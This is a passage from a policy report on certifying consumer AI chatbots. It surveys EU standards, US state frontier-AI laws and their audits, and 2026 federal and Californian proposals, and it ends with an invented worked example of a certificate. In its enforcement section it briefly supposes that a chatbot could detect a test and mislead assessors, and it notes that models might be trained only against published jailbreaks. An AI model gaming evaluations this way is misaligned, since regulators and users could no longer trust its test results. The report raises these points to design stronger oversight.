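To take an invented example, such a standard could require the provider of an image classifier to run four named attacks at three budgets on 1,000 fresh pictures and record the lowest accuracy. The standard could also set a pass mark, but it might leave that to the provider, since the right level for a photo album is too low for a medical device.

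Several international standards exist, but following them does not by itself create the legal presumption.

| Subject | Standard | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Managing a company's AI work | ISO/IEC 42001 | Approved in 2023 |
| Measuring how well a model classifies | ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Approved in 2022 |
| Mathematical proofs of a neural network's robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Approved in 2023 |
| Quality management under the AI Act | prEN 18286 | Draft, open for public comment from October 2025 |
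| Accuracy and robustness, bias, and cybersecurity under the AI Act | Drafts by CEN and CENELEC | Behind schedule when the EU amended the Act in July 2026 |

The first three could help a provider explain its choices to a regulator. The European standards in the last row matter most for a certificate because they would determine which attacks and group comparisons are sufficient.

If the standards are missing or inadequate, the Commission can write common specifications, which create the same presumption. Article 15 also requires it to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness. A voluntary certification scheme with a well-tested method could therefore influence what the law later requires.

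### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. The strictest duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes |
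| Published report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usual deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audit | No | No | Every year, from 2028 |

#### The Illinois audit

Illinois's law, signed in July 2026, is the only one of the three with a compulsory audit. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, the requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. The audit report has to cover:

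- whether the developer substantially complied with its duties, and any material deviations
- the developer's internal controls, including the senior staff responsible for them
- the auditor's methods and any conflicts of interest
- recommendations for improvement, where appropriate

The lead auditor must sign the report. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* adds that the developer must keep the full version for as long as the model is in use, plus five years.

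None of these items is a test result. If a developer's framework promises to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons and to have a senior executive approve its release, the auditor checks that the test and the approval took place. The developer could pass the audit even if jailbreaks got harmful answers from its chatbot half the time, unless the framework had promised a lower figure. It is easier to catch a developer breaking a precise limit than a promise of "robust safeguards", so the audit may discourage precise commitments.

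Lawyers describe the audit's scope differently. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls it a compliance audit, whereas Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* says that auditors will examine "model risks and mitigations". The report's required contents fit the first description better. An auditor could still examine the model closely to decide whether the developer followed its framework, but the law refers only to generally accepted auditing standards and best practices, few of which exist for AI.

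The developer also decides what to redact. DLA Piper (2026), another law firm, lists trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security among the permitted reasons. It also notes that the law does not define "internal controls". According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the state's emergency agency and attorney general receive the redacted copy too.

The audit still gives outsiders an independent check that they do not have now. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The attorney general can also seek a penalty, capped at $1 million the first time a developer breaks the law and at $3 million each time after that. A published finding that a company skipped its own safety tests could damage the company more than a poor score would.

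#### Reports on new models

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, and New York and Illinois largely followed it. Large developers have to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. This summary is the closest thing to a certificate in these laws because it concerns a particular model. But the developer writes it, and it covers only catastrophic risk, which leaves out ordinary accuracy, bias and most of the everyday harms that AILuminate tests for.

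The definition of a reportable incident is narrow too. *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a guide from the insurance publisher IRMI, gives examples such as a catastrophic risk that materialises, or a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury. A jailbreak that made a chatbot write abuse about disabled people would not normally count, even if it worked reliably.

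New York's law could become more specific. Governor Kathy Hochul signed its final version on 27 March 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley, reports that the law lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make detailed rules. The office could probably standardise how developers report their results, but requiring a bias test would be harder to justify because the law is about catastrophic risk.

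#### New York's testing centre

On 10 November 2026, Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. According to *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026), a report by the local news site Fingerlakes1, more than 80 scientists at institutions around the state will evaluate the safety, security and operation of the most advanced models and develop measurements and standards. Donors have given $30 million, and the State University of New York has initially invested $25 million in research. The scientists will use the state's shared AI computing facilities, so they will not depend on computing credits from the companies they test.

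New York's planned AI research centre is much closer to certification than the reporting duties are. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) lists whether systems can be manipulated among the questions the centre will study. The announced plan covers research and testing, but reports of it do not mention any power to demand access to models or any duty to publish results for each one. Without that access, the centre's scientists could test public chatbots only from outside, as Cisco does.

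### Narrower laws that require more detail

Some American rules for particular uses require the kinds of results that the frontier laws leave out. New York City's law on hiring tools, which CDT considers too narrow, requires employers to publish a summary of an independent bias audit each year. The summary gives selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, and compares each group's rate with the highest. For tools that score people, the rate is the share of each group that scores above the overall median. The audit covers only one kind of bias in one use, and it does not cover attacks.

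The US health department went further for software that holds patients' records. From January 2025, a 2024 certification rule called HTI-1 required developers of certified software to supply 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools that came with it, such as those that estimate a patient's risk of sepsis. The attributes include the tool's purpose, uses to avoid, how representative the training data were, and measures of validity and fairness in tests, but not accuracy under deliberate attack.

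Doctors and other users could see the attributes in the software, but the rule did not require developers to show them to patients. Developers had to publish only a summary of how they managed the tools' risks. In December 2025, the department proposed to remove the attributes, which it called "model cards", as part of a broader proposal to reduce its certification rules, known as HTI-5. Whether they remain depends on the final version.

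### South Korea and Singapore

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, encourages certification without requiring it. Companies that offer high-impact AI, such as systems for medical care or loan decisions, must make an effort to get it checked or certified in advance. Government bodies that want to use such AI must give priority to certified products. The country's Telecommunications Technology Association has run a voluntary certification scheme for trustworthy AI since 2023. Priority in government purchasing may attract applicants that Malta's voluntary scheme could not, but consumers benefit only if the certificates include test results as well as a mark.

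Singapore has concentrated on providing tests. AI Verify, which the government launched in 2022, combines questions about a company's processes with free software that tests models for fairness, robustness and how well their decisions can be explained. This makes testing cheap for small developers. Companies can run the software on their own computers and decide whether to share the report, so they can keep a bad result private. AI Verify sets no pass mark and does not guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias. Singapore has since added tests for products built on language models and run a pilot that paired companies with outside testers.

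## How certification could become compulsory for consumer-facing models

A law that made companies publish a certificate like ExampleChat's would have to specify which models it covers, who must get them certified, whether a bad result keeps a product off the market, and who writes the tests. Several American proposals in 2026 answered some of these questions. One, on chatbots that children use, became law in California in September.

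### What the law would have to define

The simplest way to choose which models must be certified is by size, measured by computing power or the developer's revenue. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill of this type in 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that it would set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether a system operated in a high-risk setting. Although size is a reasonable guide to whether a model could help someone build a weapon, it doesn't predict everyday harm well, because even a small model in a companion app can give a teenager dangerous advice.

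Lawmakers can also base requirements on what a product does. California's new law, SB 1119, covers companion chatbots, which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect this definition to include some general-purpose chatbots, since a company does not have to market its product as a companion. AB 1018, a Californian bill, would have covered automated decisions based on their effect on people, such as whether someone gets a government benefit. It excluded identity verification tools, so it would have left out face verification, as the EU's list of high-risk uses does.

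A certification law could combine these approaches by covering chatbots above a certain number of users, all companion chatbots, and any system that helps make decisions about a person's credit, job or housing. Counting users would work better than counting revenue because many popular chatbots are free. The law should include small companion apps because, as the website trust seals showed, the sellers who gain most from looking respectable are not always trustworthy.

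The main duty should fall on the deployer, who chooses the system prompt, filters and settings that users get. SB 1119 does this by regulating the "operator", the person who makes the chatbot available in California. But a small deployer that rents a model cannot run white-box attacks on it, so the law should also require the developer to have the bare model tested and pass the results to the deployer. Aviation similarly uses one certificate for the engine and another for the whole aircraft.

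If the law required only disclosure, a company could sell a product with any test result as long as it published it. Requiring a minimum score would keep the worst products off the market. American cars are subject to both kinds of rule. They must meet federal safety standards, and since 2007 new cars have had to show their government crash-test ratings on the window sticker. For AI, a minimum makes sense only where the harm is serious and the test is reliable. A minimum also needs to come with a limit on how often a model refuses harmless requests.

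Attacks written into the statute would be out of date before the legislature could amend it. Standards bodies can also be slow, as the EU found. Under SB 813, each assessor proposes its own benchmarks, so results from different assessors may not be comparable. It would be better for the statute to list the results every certificate must show, and for a public agency to choose the standard tests and revise them every six months. Assessors would still draw fresh requests and add adaptive attacks of their own.

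### Routes from voluntary to compulsory

A government can start by buying only certified products, which gives suppliers a reason to apply for certification and requires no new government power over private sales. American car safety began this way. In 1964, Congress told the federal purchasing agency to set safety standards for the cars it bought, and the agency listed 17 features for 1967 models. A 1966 law made safety standards compulsory for all new cars, and the first standards drew heavily on the agency's list. The US road safety agency later estimated that vehicle safety technology saved about 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

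Government purchasing rules may work less well for chatbots than for cars. Building two versions of a car is expensive, but a company can easily give a government department a stricter filter than it gives the public. A purchasing rule should therefore require a certificate for the consumer version too.

Another route is to give certified companies an advantage in court. This appeals most to companies that expect to be sued, but too large an advantage removes their reason to keep improving the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court ruled that patients generally cannot use state law to challenge the safety of a medical device that went through the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) full approval process. But a year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, it let a musician who had lost an arm after an injection sue over the drug's warnings, although the FDA had approved them.

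The drug rule is the better model for AI because it gives the seller a reason to respond to dangers discovered after approval. New ways to jailbreak chatbots appear all the time, so a developer should not be safe from lawsuits just because its chatbot resisted last year's jailbreaks. SB 813 comes close to the drug rule because it treats an audit as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

Insurers could charge less to cover certified products. They have good reason to prefer strict assessors, since they pay the claims when an assessor is wrong. American car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which in 2012 introduced a crash test in which only the front corner on the driver's side hits the barrier. Only three of the first 11 cars tested got one of the top two ratings, and manufacturers then redesigned many models to do better.

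Some carmakers improved only the side that the Institute tested. In 2016, it ran the same crash test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs with the top rating for the driver's side, and only one did equally well. Chatbot developers could similarly train their models to resist the published jailbreaks but not close variations of them, which is another reason to use fresh tests. Insurance also gives developers little incentive unless they expect to pay for the harm their products do.

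Making certification a condition of sale is the strongest route, because it also covers companies that expect a bad result. In 1962, Congress required drug makers to prove that their medicines worked, and the Food and Drug Administration reviewed those already on sale. By 1984, it had found 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. But the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the requirement had cut the number of new medicines by more than half.

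Connected devices show how slowly voluntary rules can work. In 2018, Britain published a code of practice that asked manufacturers of these devices to provide a public way to report security flaws. Three years later, only about a fifth of manufacturers had one. Since April 2024, British law has required a public way to report flaws in devices sold to consumers, and has banned easily guessed default passwords. The requirements are modest, and manufacturers declare their own compliance, but the law applies to every seller.

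A sensible order for AI would be to require certificates in purchasing first, then make disclosure a condition of sale. Minimum required results could follow once several assessors get similar figures for the same product.

### The proposals of 2026

None of the main American proposals would give the public anything like the specimen certificate. The table shows how close each comes.

| Proposal | Status | Who must be assessed | What the public would see |
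|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft from June 2026 | Large frontier developers | The developer's own safety reports |
| FRONTIER Act | In House committees since July 2026 | Frontier developers, with duties that depend on size | The developer's model cards |
| SB 1119 (California) | Signed in September 2026 | Large operators of companion chatbots that admit children | A high-level summary of an audit |
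| AB 2023 (California) | Shelved in August 2026 | Operators of companion chatbots | Reports by the state's Attorney General |
| AB 1018 (California) | Not passed | Nobody, in its last version | No test results |
| Anthropic's framework | Company proposal from June 2026 | Developers of the most powerful models | An evaluator's review of the developer's risk report |

#### The federal bills

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the draft of the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that it covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to hire an "independent verification organization", a term California also uses. Under section 112, a federal centre for AI standards would license and oversee these organisations, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*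 (2026).

According to IAPP's *A view from DC*, the audits would take place twice a year and the verifiers would get a liability shield. Twice a year is a good interval for chatbots. The shield might attract more verifiers, but it would also remove one of their reasons to be careful.

McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft is aimed mainly at frontier developers, so most companies that only use AI would have no new duties. A small company that built a companion app on someone else's model would probably have none either.

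In July, the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they had developed as part of the same framework. The Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* lists model cards and independent audits among the bill's requirements. Model cards would inform the public about particular models, but developers would write them. The bill also focuses on catastrophic risk, which PolicyRisk's *FRONTIER Act* summarises as harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. Bias and most everyday harms fall well below that threshold.

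LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. It will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027. The broader draft would also restrict state regulation for three years, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, which is a further obstacle to its passage. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Republican, called overriding state law a "non-starter", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

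#### California's audit of companion chatbots

SB 1119 is now the closest thing in American law to compulsory assessment of a consumer chatbot. It is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025. *A Victory for Children*, from Senator Steve Padilla's office, reports votes of 39 to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly.

From July 2027, the enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), requires operators that admit children to assess the risks before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot. The assessment must summarise the results of any tests for each type of harm. If the operator used only public benchmarks, it must explain why. An outside auditor must check the operator's compliance by January 2029, or before the chatbot's first release if that is later. Further audits are due every two years and before any substantial change that the operator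 assesses as riskier for children.

The auditor's report must document the operator's tests of its safeguards, so test results will often exist, but the public gets only a "high-level summary" of the report. The state's Attorney General gets a separate summary and can ask for the full report only "for cause". One audit can also cover a group of comparable chatbots, which makes it harder to tell how well any one did. If the legislature required the public summary to give test results for each chatbot, much of the audit would serve as a certificate at little extra cost.

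An operator that keeps children out does not need the audit. ExampleChat is for adults, so its operator could avoid the audit by checking users' ages. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032.

AB 2023, the Assembly's companion to SB 1119, called for annual audits and reports by the Attorney General, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2023 (Wicks)* (2026). CalMatters' *AB 2023* (2026) records that the bill moved to the inactive file on 30 August at the request of Senator Padilla, one of SB 1119's authors. An early version of SB 1119 also required the Attorney General to publish an annual report on the audits, but the final law does not.

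#### The audits that AB 1018 lost

AB 1018 could have provided evidence about models that make decisions about people who never see them. Earlier versions of the bill required third-party audits and made developers evaluate their systems' performance. *Automated decision systems legislation reactivated* (2026), by OCBC, an Orange County business group that opposed the bill, reports that amendments in August 2026 removed the audits and impact assessments. The amended bill would mainly have required developers to give deployers instructions and technical information.

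The group still opposed the weaker bill. CalMatters' *AB 1018* (2026) shows no final Senate vote after 30 August. The two-year session has since ended, so the bill's supporters will have to introduce a new one.

#### Anthropic and the aviation model

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI regulation modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes his essay, in which he argues that frontier models should undergo testing and auditing, and that the government should block or reverse their release if they fail. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test models above a certain amount of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. In 2024, Anthropic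 had argued for trying out a testing system before deciding on standards. Xinhua reports that in September OpenAI also urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements.

Anthropic's accompanying framework would require developers to engage an independent evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. The evaluator would publish a review stating any disagreement with the developer's main claims about risk. The public would get an independent opinion, but the framework does not expressly require figures for each model, and the four risks it covers do not include bias or bad advice. Both companies can also afford such tests more easily than most of their rivals.

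Aviation is a good precedent for requiring tests before release, but it also shows what can go wrong when the regulator relies on the manufacturer. The Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the certification work on the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down, and 346 people died. An AI regulator that let developers' staff run the tests would take a similar risk.

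### Enforcement

A certificate can be false because the developer lied to the assessor or because the assessor invented a result. The law needs penalties for both, and a named person who can be held responsible. SB 1119 lost some of these safeguards. The legislature wrote two versions of its audit section and made the choice between them depend on AB 1405, the law on registering auditors. Now that Newsom has signed AB 1405, the version that should apply leaves out the lead auditor's signature under penalty of perjury and the description of the audit's methods.

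AB 1405 has its own rules on auditors' conduct. Xinhua reports that it defines a covered audit as SB 813 does, and the child safety audit seems to fit that definition. But auditors don't have to register until 1 January 2029, the deadline for existing chatbots' first audit, so an operator could use an unregistered auditor for that audit.

Regulators also need to check the products that people use. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and ran the engine more cleanly during it. The cars passed in the laboratory, but researchers who measured emissions on the road in 2014 found up to 35 times the legal limit. A chatbot that detects a test could similarly mislead an assessor. A regulator should buy ordinary subscriptions under names the deployer does not know, and mix test requests with normal ones.

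If a product fails such a check, the regulator should be able to suspend its certificate and make app stores stop offering it until the deployer fixes the problem. A fine deters companies only if breaking the rule costs more than it saves. If a company saves $2 million by releasing a chatbot before its test, and the regulator catches one such release in ten, a fine below $20 million would leave the company better off on average.

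SB 1119 sets penalties of up to $5,000 for each affected child if the operator was negligent and $15,000 if it acted intentionally. If 10,000 children were affected, the maximum would be $50 million for negligence or $150 million for an intentional violation, enough to deter most companies. Public prosecutors can seek these penalties for any violation.

Families can sue only if a child was harmed by a violation of certain safety duties, such as the rules on crisis support and harmful output. They cannot sue just because an operator skipped its audit. This division is reasonable because a missing audit affects everyone equally, while an injured child needs compensation. A certification law could also let customers sue if they relied on a figure that the company knew was false.

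### Objections to a mandate

The most serious objection is that the tests are not good enough. AILuminate's judge often mistook safe answers for unsafe ones, and CDT points out that experts do not agree on the main risks or how they might arise. These are strong reasons to delay setting a pass mark, but much weaker reasons to withhold the results, since a certificate can include the judge's error rates and the name of the test. Compulsory testing would also give researchers far more data for improving the tests.

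Cost matters most for small developers. In the earlier example, certification costs $200,000 a year, which is 0.04 percent of revenue for a company that earns $500 million but 20 percent for one that earns $1 million. SB 1119's exemption solves this problem but leaves children who use small companion apps less protected. It would be better to fund certification from a common pool, with fees based on revenue. Small deployers could also reuse the developer's results and pay only for testing their own prompt and filter.

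Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safety training and offer the result to the public. The original developer cannot prevent this and should not be responsible for every altered copy. Whoever offers an altered model to consumers should need a new certificate, since the model's fingerprint no longer matches the original's. The developer's certificate should include the model's performance without any external filter. These certificates are meant to cover only models offered to consumers, so they would not stop someone from running an altered model privately.

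Companies also worry about trade secrets. SB 1119 lets operators bar auditors from copying documents and require them to read sensitive material on the operator's premises. An enclave can add protection by running the test without showing the assessor the model. The share of unsafe answers is hard to defend as a secret, because anyone with a subscription can estimate it.

In the United States, companies could argue that a compulsory certificate violates the First Amendment by forcing them to speak. In *Zauderer* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed states to require businesses to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Crash ratings and nutrition labels are examples of factual disclosure. Courts are more suspicious of laws that make companies express opinions. In 2024, a federal appeals court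 kept part of California's children's design code on hold because that part probably violated the First Amendment by making businesses report their views on whether online content could harm children.

SB 1119's risk assessments could face a similar challenge, although they concern what the operator's own chatbot does. A certificate should be easier to defend if it reports a test result, such as an assessor getting 91 safe answers out of 100 on a named test. People could still disagree about what counts as "safe", especially for political subjects or abuse aimed at groups, so the law should let companies add a short reply. No court has yet decided this question for AI certificates.

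A company might cite its certificate as a defence in court. Under the federal law on car safety, meeting a safety standard does not exempt anyone from liability at common law. A certification law should include the same rule. The certificate's list of untested risks would also help an injured person, because the company could hardly claim to have tested for those risks.

### One chatbot under a certification law

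Suppose a law like this applied to ExampleChat 4.1, the invented chatbot in the specimen certificate. Its developer also offers it to the public in an app, so the developer has both duties. A second company uses the same model, with its own system prompt, in a meal-planning app.

The law requires both companies to publish all their results and sets two limits, invented for this example. At least 85 percent of answers to known jailbreaks must be safe, even at the lower end of the margin of error. The chatbot may refuse at most 10 percent of harmless questions on sensitive subjects, even at the upper end.

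ExampleChat gave safe answers 91.0 percent of the time, plus or minus 1.0 point, so the lower end of the range is 90.0 percent. It refused 6.2 percent of the harmless questions. If the assessor asked 1,000 harmless questions, the upper end of the range for refusals would be about 7.7 percent, so ExampleChat passes both tests. The meal-planning company reuses the results for the bare model and pays for a shorter test of its own prompt and filter.

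| Date | What happens | Status of the ExampleChat app |
|---|---|---|
| 2 November 2026 | The developer fixes version 4.1 and registers its fingerprints | Not yet certified |
| 1 December 2026 | The assessor issues the certificate | Certified until 31 May 2027 |
| 10 February 2027 | The developer changes the filter to stop a new jailbreak and reports this the same day | Provisional |
| 3 March 2027 | A short comparison finds that the new filter is no worse | Certified again, still until 31 May |
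| 12 April 2027 | The developer moves all users to version 4.2 before its test is finished | No valid certificate |
| 26 April 2027 | The assessor confirms the change and withdraws the old certificate | Off sale |

Version 4.2 has new weights, so the certificate stops covering the app on 12 April even if the new version is safer. The app still displays the old certificate. A weekly external check raises an alarm, a second check gives the same result, and the developer cannot supply an attestation with the registered fingerprint. Because the developer knowingly served another model under the certificate, the assessor withdraws the certificate instead of suspending it, and the regulator imposes a fine.

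Version 4.2 then gives 85.8 percent safe answers in its test, plus or minus 1.2 points. It fails because the lower end of that range, 84.6 percent, is below the limit. The developer has to improve it and pay for another full test on fresh requests, and the next certificate will show that the retest was a second attempt. The meal-planning app still runs version 4.1 with the prompt and filter that its assessor tested, so its own certificate remains valid.
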